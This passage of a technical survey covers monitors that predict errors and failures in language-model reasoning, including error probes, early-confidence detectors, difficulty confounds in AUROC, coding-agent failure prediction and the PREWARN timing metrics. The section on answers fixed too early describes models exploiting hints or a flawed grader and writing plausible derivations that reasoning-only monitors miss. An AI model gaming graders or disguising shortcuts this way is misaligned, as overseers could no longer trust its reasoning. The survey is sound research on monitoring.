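The GeoReason method averages the hidden states within each step and treats the resulting vectors as points on a path. It projects the path onto a few directions in which first errors differ most from correct steps. For each step, it then records the position, the change since the previous step and the change in that change. The *transport cost* of a step is the average squared distance from these features to those of correct steps, and an unusually high cost suggests an error.

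Alvarez and Baheri prove that the method finds the right step if the first error stands out clearly enough. For a first error at step τ, they show that

P(correct step found) ≥ 1 − *a* − *b* − (τ − 1)ε

Here *a* bounds the chance that the estimated costs are inaccurate, *b* bounds the chance that the first error does not stand out, and ε bounds the chance that a single correct step looks like an error. With *a* = *b* = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee is 85 per cent when the first error is at step 6 but only 40 per cent when it is at step 51, because each additional correct step could raise a false alarm. The guarantee does not cover errors whose hidden states look like those of correct steps.

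The detector has two versions. One, the *teacher*, requires labels showing which steps of a trace are correct before it can score that trace, so it serves only to estimate how much information the hidden states contain. That estimate may be too high because the teacher measures each step relative to the average of the trace's correct steps, and a point tends to lie closer to an average that includes it. If the hidden states were random noise and five steps were correct, the expected squared distance from the average of those five would be 0.8 times the variance for the correct steps and 1.2 times for the others.

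The *student* learns to imitate the teacher from hidden states alone, so it can score new traces without labels. Like Itkin's network for factual text, it can't run while the model is writing, because it reads the whole trace in both directions. It outperformed detectors based on entropy, attention or ordinary probes on the kinds of data used in training, but its performance fell sharply on other datasets and language models.

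*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first error a detector can find may come after the mistake that caused it. Suppose the model writes that Noether died in 1925, correctly subtracts her birth year, 1882, to get 43, and then mentions that she moved to the United States in 1933. The contradiction appears in the third step, two steps after the mistake. An alarm at the subtraction would come before the contradiction but still too late to precede the mistake.

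### Answers fixed too early

When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered "No" and then invented factors, committing to an answer before working it out. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this pattern in longer traces. They studied *shortcut reasoning*, in which the model takes the answer from a hint or exploits a flaw in how its answers are graded, and then writes a plausible derivation.

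After each reasoning step, one method inserts text that ends the reasoning and makes the model start its answer. It measures the entropy of the next-token probabilities, treats low entropy as confidence in an answer, and averages this confidence over the trace. For example, if a hint gave Noether's age as 53, the model might favor "53" before it had written her birth or death date.

In one test, the prompt stated that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer. In another, the researchers trained the model on questions whose index number was the answer. In a third, they trained it with a grader that also accepted any number divisible by 5. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, the method separated shortcut traces from honest ones with AUROCs of 0.78, 0.87 and 0.93 respectively. The figures were lower on code problems, at 0.64, 0.77 and 0.77. Code answers are longer, so the first token's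 distribution probably contains less information about the rest.

GPT-4o, which judged only the written reasoning, was less accurate in all six tests. This is understandable, since a derivation written to fit a leaked answer may contain no errors.

High early confidence does not by itself predict a wrong answer. In the two tests with hints, a trace counted as a shortcut only if its answer was correct with the hint and wrong without it, so every shortcut trace ended in a correct answer. A model may also be confident early because a question is easy. The published scores average confidence over the whole trace, so they don't show how well the method would work as an alarm after the first few steps.

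### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

An error in a chain of thought doesn't always make the final answer wrong, so detecting errors and forecasting the answer are different tasks. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested them separately in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They created arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, like changing "53" to "43" in the Noether trace. Some replacements were off by one, while others used the wrong operation, unit, percentage or power of ten. The model then continued from the altered text.

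A linear probe learned to distinguish altered problems from unaltered ones. Goel and colleagues then checked whether, among the altered problems alone, the probe gave higher scores to those that the model got wrong with the error but right without it.

| Model | Detecting the error, AUROC | Predicting a spoiled answer, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.53 |
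| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 0.989 | 0.50 |

The probe detected the errors almost perfectly but predicted their effect no better than chance. It also detected kinds of error left out of training, with AUROCs above 0.91, so it had not merely memorized particular kinds of wrong number. Goel and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that an error signal lasting several steps would predict failure better than a single high score, but neither measure predicted failure.

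The probe's training makes the near-chance results less surprising. The probe learned to give every altered problem a high score, and every problem in the second test was altered. Its training did not reward distinguishing harmful errors from harmless ones.

The second test was also small. Each model wrote 258 traces across three conditions, which implies 86 problems. Qwen3-4B solved 29.1 per cent of the unaltered versions, so at most 25 answers could count as spoiled. The comparison group, "not spoiled", mixed problems the model answered correctly despite the error with problems it got wrong both with and without the error. A probe that predicted wrong answers well could therefore score badly on this test.

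The results show that an error detector's alarm is not enough by itself to predict whether the final answer will be wrong. A probe trained on outcomes, like those of Afzal and David, might do better on the same traces.

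## How much of the early signal concerns the question rather than the run

After four tokens of reasoning, David's probe forecast wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.84. The probe may have detected that a run had started badly, or only that the problem was hard. An AUROC computed over many problems can't distinguish these explanations, and counting the pairs of runs it compares shows why.

### Splitting AUROC into two parts

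*Pooled AUROC* compares every failing response with every sound one, including pairs whose two responses answer different questions. *Within-question AUROC* uses only the pairs from the same question, and *between-question AUROC* uses only the rest. If *L* is the share of all pairs that come from the same question, then

pooled AUROC = *L* × within-question AUROC + (1 − *L*) × between-question AUROC

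Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets Noether's birthday wrong once and a more obscure mathematician's wrong nine times. A monitor that doesn't use the answers scores every Noether run 0.1 and every run of the other question 0.9. Pairing each of the ten wrong runs with each of the ten correct runs gives 100 pairs.

| Source of the two runs | Pairs | Failing run scores higher | Tie | Failing run scores lower |
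|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the Noether question | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Both from the harder question | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Failing run from the harder question, sound run from the Noether question | 81 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Failing run from the Noether question, sound run from the harder question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All pairs | 100 | 81 | 18 | 1 |

With ties counting as half, the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, although the monitor has no information about any single run. All the same-question pairs are ties, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5. With *L* = 0.18 and a between-question AUROC of 81/82, the formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

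Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give a real case with the same numbers in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. A coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs tests over many turns) solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten.

*L* shrinks as the number of questions grows. With *n* questions split evenly between these two levels of difficulty, *L* is 0.36/*n*, or 0.07 per cent for 500 questions. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured nearly the same share in 500 coding tasks with ten attempts each. Ordering every same-question pair correctly, instead of guessing, would raise a monitor's pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004.

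*L* is zero when a study has only one response per question, as with David's probe and the probes that Snyder and colleagues and Singh trained on factual questions. Their AUROCs come entirely from comparisons between different questions. The probes may still have detected something about the run, since a perfect forecast of every run would also order these pairs perfectly, but AUROC can't show whether they did.

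To determine how much of the early signal concerns the question rather than the run, researchers can collect several runs per question and compute AUROC within each question. They can instead compare the monitor with a *question-only baseline*, a forecast that uses nothing from the run.

### Adding early signals to a question-only baseline

Bulut (2026) used both methods on mathematical reasoning in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. The first experiment collected one long trace from each of two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on each of 89 competition problems. The question-only baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five simple counts such as its length, and which model was answering. A second forecast added fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of the trace, including entropy, surprisal and how much the hidden state changed from token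 to token.

Bulut pre-registered the measurements and the criterion for success, then ran the test once on problems kept out of training. Adding the early signals raised AUROC from 0.828 to 0.853, a gain of 0.026 (95 per cent interval −0.054 to +0.167). On a second target, whether the model could solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, adding them lowered AUROC by 0.090 (interval −0.213 to +0.033). Both intervals include zero, as did every interval in later checks with windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens.

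The main test had only 33 runs, and its interval includes a useful gain from early signals. When Bulut removed the official difficulty level from the baseline, its AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.91, which suggests how much chance affects a test of this size. For Gemma, the baseline ordered all 16 test runs perfectly, so early signals could not improve on it.

The second experiment is much larger but narrower in scope. Bulut took 192,315 published responses by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to 91,573 problems. He scored each response by the share of correct answers among the *other* responses to the same problem. For 92 per cent of the problems there was only one other response, so the score was whether that response was right. This proxy for difficulty uses nothing from the response being scored, yet its AUROC was 0.873. It reached 0.917 on 64 science questions with 256 responses each from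 a Llama model.

Bulut compares these figures with published probes of hidden states, whose AUROCs range from 0.79 to 0.95. The comparison shows that difficulty alone could produce scores that high. It doesn't prove that the probes relied on difficulty, because the proxy uses graded attempts at the same question, which the probes lacked and a live monitor wouldn't have for a new question.

### Reconstructing the four-token probe

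The third experiment reconstructed David's published four-token forecast. Because David had only one response per problem, Bulut used a public collection of 256 responses to each of 128 problems. The problems came from MATH, which David also used, but a different model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrote the responses. Bulut passed the published responses through a compressed copy of that model to recover the hidden states, then trained a probe on the last four tokens at ten points in the trace.

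The pooled figures below come from eight responses to each of the 128 problems. The within-question figures come from all 256 responses to the 22 problems that had enough of both outcomes.

| Tokens read | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

At the fourth token, the pooled AUROC is 0.849, close to David's 0.84, but the within-question AUROC is 0.496, so the probe couldn't distinguish failing from sound runs of the same problem. The 95 per cent interval for the within-question figure runs from 0.466 to 0.527, which rules out a strong average signal. This average weights each problem by its number of failures. Weighting by pairs, as in the formula, gives 0.515, with an interval up to 0.562. The 22 problems contain 94 per cent of the failures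 in the collection, so the different sets of responses behind the pooled and within-question figures are unlikely to explain the gap.

The fall in the pooled column needs another explanation. Bulut suggests that the first hidden states still contain much information about the prompt, and that this information fades as the model writes. But David's AUROC stayed near 0.8 past token 100, whereas the reconstruction's was about 0.55. The reconstruction reproduces David's result at the fourth token but not at later ones, so it can't show how much of David's later signal came from difficulty.

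Bulut then looked for a run-level signal that the original probe might have missed. In one check, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training, so the probe could learn only from differences between runs. Its within-question AUROC was 0.490 at token 4, 0.556 at token 32 (interval 0.522 to 0.588), and between 0.52 and 0.54 at later points. Bulut also trained a separate probe for each problem. At token 4, these probes worked well on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92, but those three contained only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of the three, the failing responses were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model did hardly any reasoning in them.

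A small signal therefore exists, at least in some problems. Bulut's experiments used small models with compressed weights, the probe results cover only mathematics, and a linear probe may miss signals that another method could find. None of the three experiments rules out the possibility that early hidden states contain information about the run.

### Restarting with the same budget

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* also examines claims that reasoning traces contain breakthroughs, points after which the model suddenly becomes able to solve the problem. Researchers look for breakthroughs by cutting a trace and sampling continuations, the same method used to estimate the failure probability V(*t*). They usually limit the length of each continuation, and this limit can create an apparent breakthrough.

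For example, suppose a solution takes 3,000 tokens and each continuation may use 1,024. The model fails from a prefix of 1,000 tokens and succeeds from one of 2,000, because the rest of the solution now fits. Nothing special needs to have happened in between. As a control, Bulut compared each prefix with a fresh attempt that had the same total number of tokens:

advantage = success rate from the prefix − success rate of a restart with *t* + 1,024 tokens

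A prefix counted as a breakthrough if the model succeeded from it at least 75 per cent of the time, did so again at the next cut, and had an advantage of at least 0.5. Three cases passed, but in two of them a restart with 4,096 tokens also solved the problem. That left one real breakthrough among 178 problem-model pairs.

Continuing from the prefix beat restarting in all nine long-prefix cases with exactly matched budgets, with a median advantage of 0.31. But when the four long-prefix cases without an exact match are included, some restart also reached the 75 per cent threshold in 11 of the 13. The prefixes therefore mostly saved tokens. A fall in V(*t*) measured with short continuations may likewise mean only that less work remains.

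### The same test on coding agents

Coding agents allow larger tests because several public collections contain repeated attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on the first turns of each run, using features such as message length, error messages, repetition and the words used. The table gives their results for 80,036 runs by three Llama models. Both runs in each same-task pair also come from the same model.

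| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate on the task, nothing from the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The forecast with the highest pooled AUROC uses no information from the run. The within-task column shows a real signal that grows as the agent works. Runs that finish early drop out of the later rows, which could change the result, so the researchers repeated the comparison on 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns. Within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

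For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 from two to twenty turns, in 67,074 runs. A third collection, with 17 models, fits the idea that weaker agents fail more predictably. Within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. That collection has only about 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 60 per model, so the figures for individual models are rough.

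Hidden states provided little more signal. On one open model, probes after one to ten turns had an average AUROC of 0.513 within task. The test had enough data to detect an AUROC of about 0.554, so it may have missed a weaker signal. Three simple measures of length had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every point, but only 0.502 to 0.503 within task. EarlyEval, a released monitor, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but 0.49 to 0.52 within task after the agent's first step.

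A study that mixes several models has a second confound, because a predictor can rank two runs by recognizing which came from the weaker model. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) analyzed seven models that had each tried the same 500 programming issues once, so any two runs on the same issue came from different models.

Among runs still going after 20 steps, an issue's failure rate with 16 other models predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.924. Predictors that used the text of the run reached about 0.62. Within issues, those predictors scored about 0.61, while each model's overall failure rate scored 0.72 without using the run. When the usually stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded, the predictors' AUROC dropped to 0.42. They had partly learned to identify which model wrote each run, although their inputs did not include the model's name.

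Shi and Assunção then added each predictor's score to a baseline of issue difficulty and model identity. They had decided beforehand to treat any change in pooled AUROC smaller than 0.02 as zero, and all 18 versions of the predictor produced changes below that threshold. This is stronger evidence against a gain than simply failing to detect one. However, the result covers only pooled AUROC, which a run-level signal would change little, and only two kinds of text-based predictor, not predictors that use hidden states.

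### Certainty early and late in a response

Monitors that use token probabilities show a similar split. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models on two mathematics competitions and a set of science questions. Its main measure was the *logit gap*, averaged over the whole response. The logit gap is the difference in log probability between the most likely next token and the twentieth most likely. A large gap means that one token has a much higher probability than most others.

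The correct response had the larger average gap in 58.3 per cent of pairs from the same question and 80.1 per cent of pairs from different questions. About 99 per cent of all pairs came from different questions, so the pooled AUROC of 0.799 barely reflects the weaker same-question result.

Those results use finished responses. The test relevant to early prediction averages the gap over only the first 1,000 tokens. Its within-question AUROC was 0.500, which is chance level. To measure how well the same tokens distinguished between questions, the researchers took pairs of questions and checked whether the one the model answered correctly more often also had the higher average certainty. It did in 72.3 per cent of pairs, almost as many as with the full response (74.0 per cent). The final 1,000 tokens had a within-question AUROC of 0.626, so the limited information that certainty provides about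 the run appears mostly near the end.

Part of the advantage for questions comes from questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong, which are easy to tell apart. When Zhou and colleagues removed them, the full-response figure for questions fell from 74.0 to 66.6 per cent. That is not clearly above the within-question AUROC, which is 0.615 if every question counts equally.

### Evidence for a signal about the run

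Kim and colleagues found that models succeed much less often when they continue from the start of a wrong trace than from the start of a correct one. A trace must therefore contain some information about the run by its middle, and a good enough monitor could in principle detect it.

The clearest evidence from early in a response comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026). The experiments used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model judged whether statements in artificial logic questions were true, false or unknown. Kirin trained a probe on the hidden states of the first 48 tokens, using only responses that had not stated an answer by then.

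In the first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. The probe's lead was much smaller on a second set of 1,164 questions, where the baseline also included facts about the question, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps it required. There the baseline reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, but the interval for the gain, from −0.006 to 0.109, included zero.

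Kirin then compared correct and incorrect responses to the same question. Among 73 pairs from questions kept out of training, the probe gave the correct response the better score 74 per cent of the time (interval 64 to 83 per cent). The question's difficulty can't explain this, because both responses in a pair answer the same question.

Timing may explain most of this signal. Kirin also scored all 237 pairs in the second set, using probes trained on other questions. The probes were right in 76 per cent of the 185 pairs where the incorrect response stated its answer first, but in only 52 per cent of the other 52 pairs. They seem to detect that the model is about to answer hastily, which is also how runs failed in two of Bulut's three predictable problems. Predicting that whichever run answers first is wrong would be correct in 78 per cent of the pairs, but this can't be done until one run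 has answered. Kirin ran the timing analysis after seeing the main result, so it needs confirmation on new data.

The signal was also present in the text. A simple classifier using the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens was right in 75 per cent of the 73 pairs. The probe was right in only 53 per cent of same-question pairs on school mathematics problems and 57 per cent on a closely related model, and both intervals included 50 per cent. The positive result therefore rests on one model and one artificial task.

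These five studies cover mathematics, science questions, logic and agent tasks, which are mostly programming. They don't measure invented names or dates. A run-level signal may be even harder to find for those errors, because two runs can share every word up to the error, as with Noether's birthday. Longer factual answers give runs more chances to diverge before an error.

### Matching the signal to the decision

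A question-level signal is enough to decide how much computation to spend on a question. Zhou and colleagues used early certainty to set the number of responses to sample. Their system sampled until 32 responses had a high enough average gap in their first 1,000 tokens, or until it reached 256 responses, and then took a majority vote. It generated 82.4 per cent fewer tokens than always sampling 256 responses, while accuracy fell from 78.71 to 78.44 per cent.

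Choosing among those responses requires a signal about the run. When the system gave more weight to votes from responses with high certainty in their last 500 tokens, accuracy rose to 79.54 per cent. The system could measure that certainty only after each response was complete, so it saved no tokens on the responses themselves.

Whether retrying after an alarm helps also depends on why the run is failing. In the example with two birthdays, nine of the ten failures are on the harder question. A monitor based on difficulty flags those nine, but a new run on that question succeeds only one time in ten. The monitor misses the single failure on the Noether question, which a retry would fix nine times in ten. Shi and Assunção make the same point about coding agents and match each cause of failure to a response: stopping or asking a person when the issue is hard, switching models when the model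 is weak, and retrying when only this run went wrong.

Failures of the last kind are common. In another dataset, two Llama models tried each of 522 issues at least four times. Shi and Assunção attributed 42 per cent of the variation in outcomes to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. Retrying could fix many of those failures, but the predictors Shi and Assunção tested could not identify them.

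Stopping a run partway through requires the most accurate run-level forecast. In simulations with one set of coding tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that adding a rule for stopping runs after five turns increased the number of tasks solved only when within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the token budget. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

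## How early prediction is scored

Within-question AUROC separates a bad run from a hard question, but it does not measure when the monitor raises its alarm. To find out whether an alarm came in time, researchers need the positions of the first alarm and the onset of the error.

### Equal AUROC, different timing

Suppose a model falls into a repetition loop at token 1,000 and stays in it until the 4,096-token limit. Three monitors score the response as the model writes it, and each raises an alarm when its score reaches 0.5. Each score changes only at the tokens listed in the table.

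| Monitor | Token 400 | Token 950 | Token 1,000 (onset) | Token 1,100 | Token 3,000 | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 600 tokens before the onset |
| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 50 tokens before the onset |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 100 tokens after the onset |

Response-level AUROC uses only the highest score in each response, which is 0.95 for all three monitors. If no sound response scores above 0.4, all three have a perfect AUROC of 1, although monitor C never gives a warning.

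De Negri and colleagues measured how much two monitors with the same AUROC can differ in how early they warn. They took three probes that detect loops in Apertus, each with an AUROC of at least 0.998, and changed the scores within every response in two ways. Both changes kept the response's highest score, and therefore the AUROC. When they shuffled the scores at random, which scattered the loop's high scores over the whole text, the first alarm came before the loop in 95 to 96 per cent of the loops flagged. When they deleted every score except the highest, the first alarm came before the loop in only 1 to 2 per cent. Nobody could run the shuffled version while a response is being written, because it moves scores from the loop to earlier tokens.

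### The precedent in medicine

Hospitals use programs meant to warn of an illness before it begins. One of the most common is the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 20 minutes. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They scored each stay by its highest risk estimate, just as response-level AUROC scores each response by its highest token estimate. They also varied which estimates they included.

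| Estimates included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians appeared to recognize it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Kamran and colleagues counted sepsis as recognized when a clinician first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a clinician had already acted. Before that first order, the model did no better than chance. About 5 per cent of the hospital stays it flagged involved sepsis, the same share as among all stays.

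The model's use of clinicians' orders doesn't explain the whole drop. The result for a simple comparison model that ignored those orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, perhaps because less is known about a patient early in a stay. Judging each stay by its highest estimate may also have contributed. The median patient with sepsis met the criteria 5 hours after admission, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. If the stays without sepsis kept all their estimates, they had many more chances to produce a high one.

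The results come from one medical center, and other evidence is less discouraging. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, excluding estimates made after orders for blood cultures and antibiotics hardly lowered AUROC. Under one definition of sepsis, excluding estimates made after the first lactate order lowered AUROC to 0.75, which is still well above chance.

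The score also depends on whether each patient or each estimate counts as one case. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 of the Epic model in four American health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but also many false alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored the same version in two ways in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest estimate before sepsis onset, and 0.62 when they counted every estimate separately.

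A warning can also come before the official onset and still be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. An alarm 5 hours before that point would count as early but come 2 hours after the average time at which the clinicians would have started treatment.

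Research on epileptic seizures offers a stricter rule. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2003 framework that scores predictions by the share of seizures predicted and the rate of false predictions, with two time limits fixed in advance. The *prediction horizon* is the minimum notice an alarm must give, and the *occurrence period* is the window after the horizon in which the seizure must begin. With a 10-minute horizon and a 30-minute occurrence period, an alarm at 2:00 is correct only if the seizure begins between 2:10 and 2:40.

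### PREWARN step by step

PREWARN applies the same principles to language models. It requires a score for every token, a label for every response and the point where each failure begins, in both a validation set and a test set.

The first step sets the threshold. The user chooses a *false-alarm budget* β, the largest share of sound responses that may set off an alarm. PREWARN then finds the lowest threshold τ that stays within this budget on the validation set:

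τ\* = min{τ : sound responses with an alarm ≤ β × all sound responses}

For example, suppose there are 100 sound validation responses and β is 5 per cent. The responses are ranked by their highest token score, in descending order. If the sixth response's highest score is 0.62, a threshold just above 0.62 gives at most five false alarms. A user more concerned about missed failures than false alarms can instead fix the share of failures missed.

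In the second step, the monitor runs on the test set with the threshold unchanged. PREWARN flags every token whose score reaches the threshold, and the first flagged token, α, is the response's first alarm.

The third step compares the alarms with the onset *o*. Let *F* be the set of failing responses and *A* the set of failing responses with an alarm anywhere. The main measures are:

- detection rate = |*A*| / |*F*|
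- early-warning rate = |{responses in *A* with α < *o*}| / |*A*|
- lead = median of α − *o* over *A*, so a negative lead is a warning
- warning coverage = flagged tokens / all tokens, within the *W* tokens before each onset
- pre-window coverage = flagged tokens / all tokens, over everything before that window

De Negri and colleagues set *W* to 256 and pool the tokens of all failing responses to compute coverage. Suppose a test set has four loops and the monitor flags no token before any loop's warning window.

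| Loop | Onset | First alarm | Alarm minus onset | Flagged in the 256 tokens before the onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 700 | −200 | 64 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,150 | −50 | 32 |
| 3 | 600 | 640 | +40 | 0 |
| 4 | 2,000 | None | None | 0 |

The detection rate is 3/4. The monitor warned of only half the loops, but the early-warning rate is 2/3 because it excludes loop 4. The lead is −50, warning coverage is 96/1,024 (0.09), and pre-window coverage is 0.

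Warning coverage can be misleading on its own. A monitor that flags a fifth of all tokens at random has a warning coverage of about 0.2, but its pre-window coverage is also about 0.2. A monitor that picked up a clear signal of an approaching loop would have much higher warning coverage than pre-window coverage.

The early-warning rate needs a comparison as well, since even random alarms sometimes precede a loop. PREWARN compares each monitor with *random alarms*, which flag every token with the same probability *q*. For sound validation responses of length *T*, *q* satisfies

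average of [1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*] = β

If a loop begins at token 1,000 of 4,096 and the chance of a random alarm at each token, *q*, is 0.0001, the first alarm comes before the loop in 28 per cent of the responses that have an alarm. A monitor's early alarms count as evidence of a signal only if they precede the loop more often than random alarms would.

Unlike the seizure framework, the early-warning rate sets no minimum or maximum notice. An alarm one token before the onset counts the same as one 2,000 tokens before it. The lead partly shows this difference, but because it is a median, it can hide a mix of very early and very late alarms.

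### Warnings of repetition loops

De Negri and colleagues tested PREWARN on loops in Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with random sampling. The training, validation and main test data came from five sources of prompts, covering subjects such as mathematics and instruction following. They used two more sources, programming contests and medical reasoning, only for testing.

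Their *frozen probe* is a linear probe on the unmodified model's hidden states. They trained it to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset and continuing after it. Obeso et al. and Lu et al. instead trained their probes with a penalty for high scores before an error.

For comparison, a length-only rule scores token 4,096 as 1 and every other token as 0. Every loop in the study reaches the 4,096-token limit and few sound responses do, so the rule identifies loops almost perfectly, but only once the output is complete. The table gives results on the main test set with a false-alarm budget of 5 per cent.

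| Measure | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops in the test set | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| AUROC, length-only rule | 0.9990 | 0.9988 | 0.9995 |
| AUROC, frozen probe | 0.9994 | 0.9986 | 0.9916 |
| Early-warning rate, length-only rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Early-warning rate, random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Early-warning rate, frozen probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Median first alarm, frozen probe | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |
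| Warning coverage, frozen probe | 0.186 | 0.087 | 0.031 |
| Pre-window coverage, frozen probe | 0.063 | 0.029 | 0.047 |

The probes flagged at least 99 per cent of the loops in every model. On Apertus and Llama, they usually did so before the loop began, and they flagged tokens about three times as often in the warning window as earlier in the response. This is good evidence of a signal that grows as the loop approaches. On Mistral, the probe flagged tokens slightly less often in the warning window than before it, so it detects loops but gives little warning of them.

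Mistral's loops also start earlier, which leaves less text on which to base a warning. Half of them begin by about token 408, compared with token 820 on Apertus and 1,138 on Llama. The Mistral figure is calculated from the length-only rule, which always raises its alarm at token 4,096, a median of 3,688 tokens after Mistral's loops begin.

Loops are so rare that most alarms are still false. On Apertus, the frozen probe flags the 116 loops, but it also flags roughly 200 sound test responses, or 5.6 per cent of them. Only about 76 of the correct alarms come before the loop starts.

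Choosing a probe by AUROC can lead to lower warning coverage. AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer of Apertus, but warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. De Negri and colleagues also ranked 27 versions of the probe on validation data, once by AUROC and once by warning coverage, and compared each ranking with the ranking by warning coverage on the test set. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.33 for the AUROC ranking and 0.94 for the warning coverage ranking.

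None of the monitors that need no training warned much more often than random alarms at this budget. One of them measured the share of word sequences that repeat earlier ones. On Apertus, its warning coverage was 0.207, higher than the frozen probe's, but its early-warning rate was only 30 per cent. It flagged many tokens in responses that were repetitive from the start, which is why PREWARN also reports pre-window coverage.

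Adding LoRA adapters below the probe more than doubled warning coverage on all three models. On Apertus, with the probe at the same layer, coverage rose from 0.186 to 0.523, but the early-warning rate rose only from 66 to 70 per cent. Most of the new flags were in responses that already had an early alarm, and many came long before the onset.

### Stricter budgets and unseen prompts

The number of warnings depends heavily on how many false alarms the user accepts. The next table gives the frozen probe's early-warning rate, with the rate for random alarms in brackets.

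| Test set and budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, 1% | 43% (22%) | 18% (32%) | 8% (15%) |
| Main test, 5% | 66% (25%) | 59% (34%) | 26% (17%) |
| Main test, 10% | 75% (28%) | 72% (37%) | 38% (20%) |
| Unseen sources, 5% | 46% (22%) | 20% (14%) | 12% (20%) |

With a budget of 1 per cent, the Llama and Mistral probes gave advance warning of loops less often than random alarms did, which shows that the probes' first alarms mostly came once the loop was visible. Random alarms would still be far worse detectors, since they flagged only 7 to 8 per cent of the loops at that budget.

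Warnings also became rarer on the two unseen sources. De Negri and colleagues kept the threshold from the familiar prompts, and the false-alarm rate fell from about 5 per cent to below 1 per cent, which means the threshold was stricter than necessary for the new sources. The early-warning rates there are close to those on the main test with a 1 per cent false-alarm budget, so much of the drop in early warnings may come from the threshold rather than a weaker signal. Resetting the threshold on a few sound responses from the new sources would test this.

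The adapted probes often warned of more loops on the unseen sources, but unevenly. On Llama, one probe warned before 95 per cent of the 73 loops in programming problems but only 2 per cent of the 60 loops in medical answers. An average over both sources would hide how rarely it warned of loops in medical answers.

### Length and the marked onset

A probe can also seem to predict loops by measuring the response's length so far. In Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after the point where most sound responses end, so position alone makes a loop more likely. In all three models, every probe flagged more tokens in sound responses as they grew longer.

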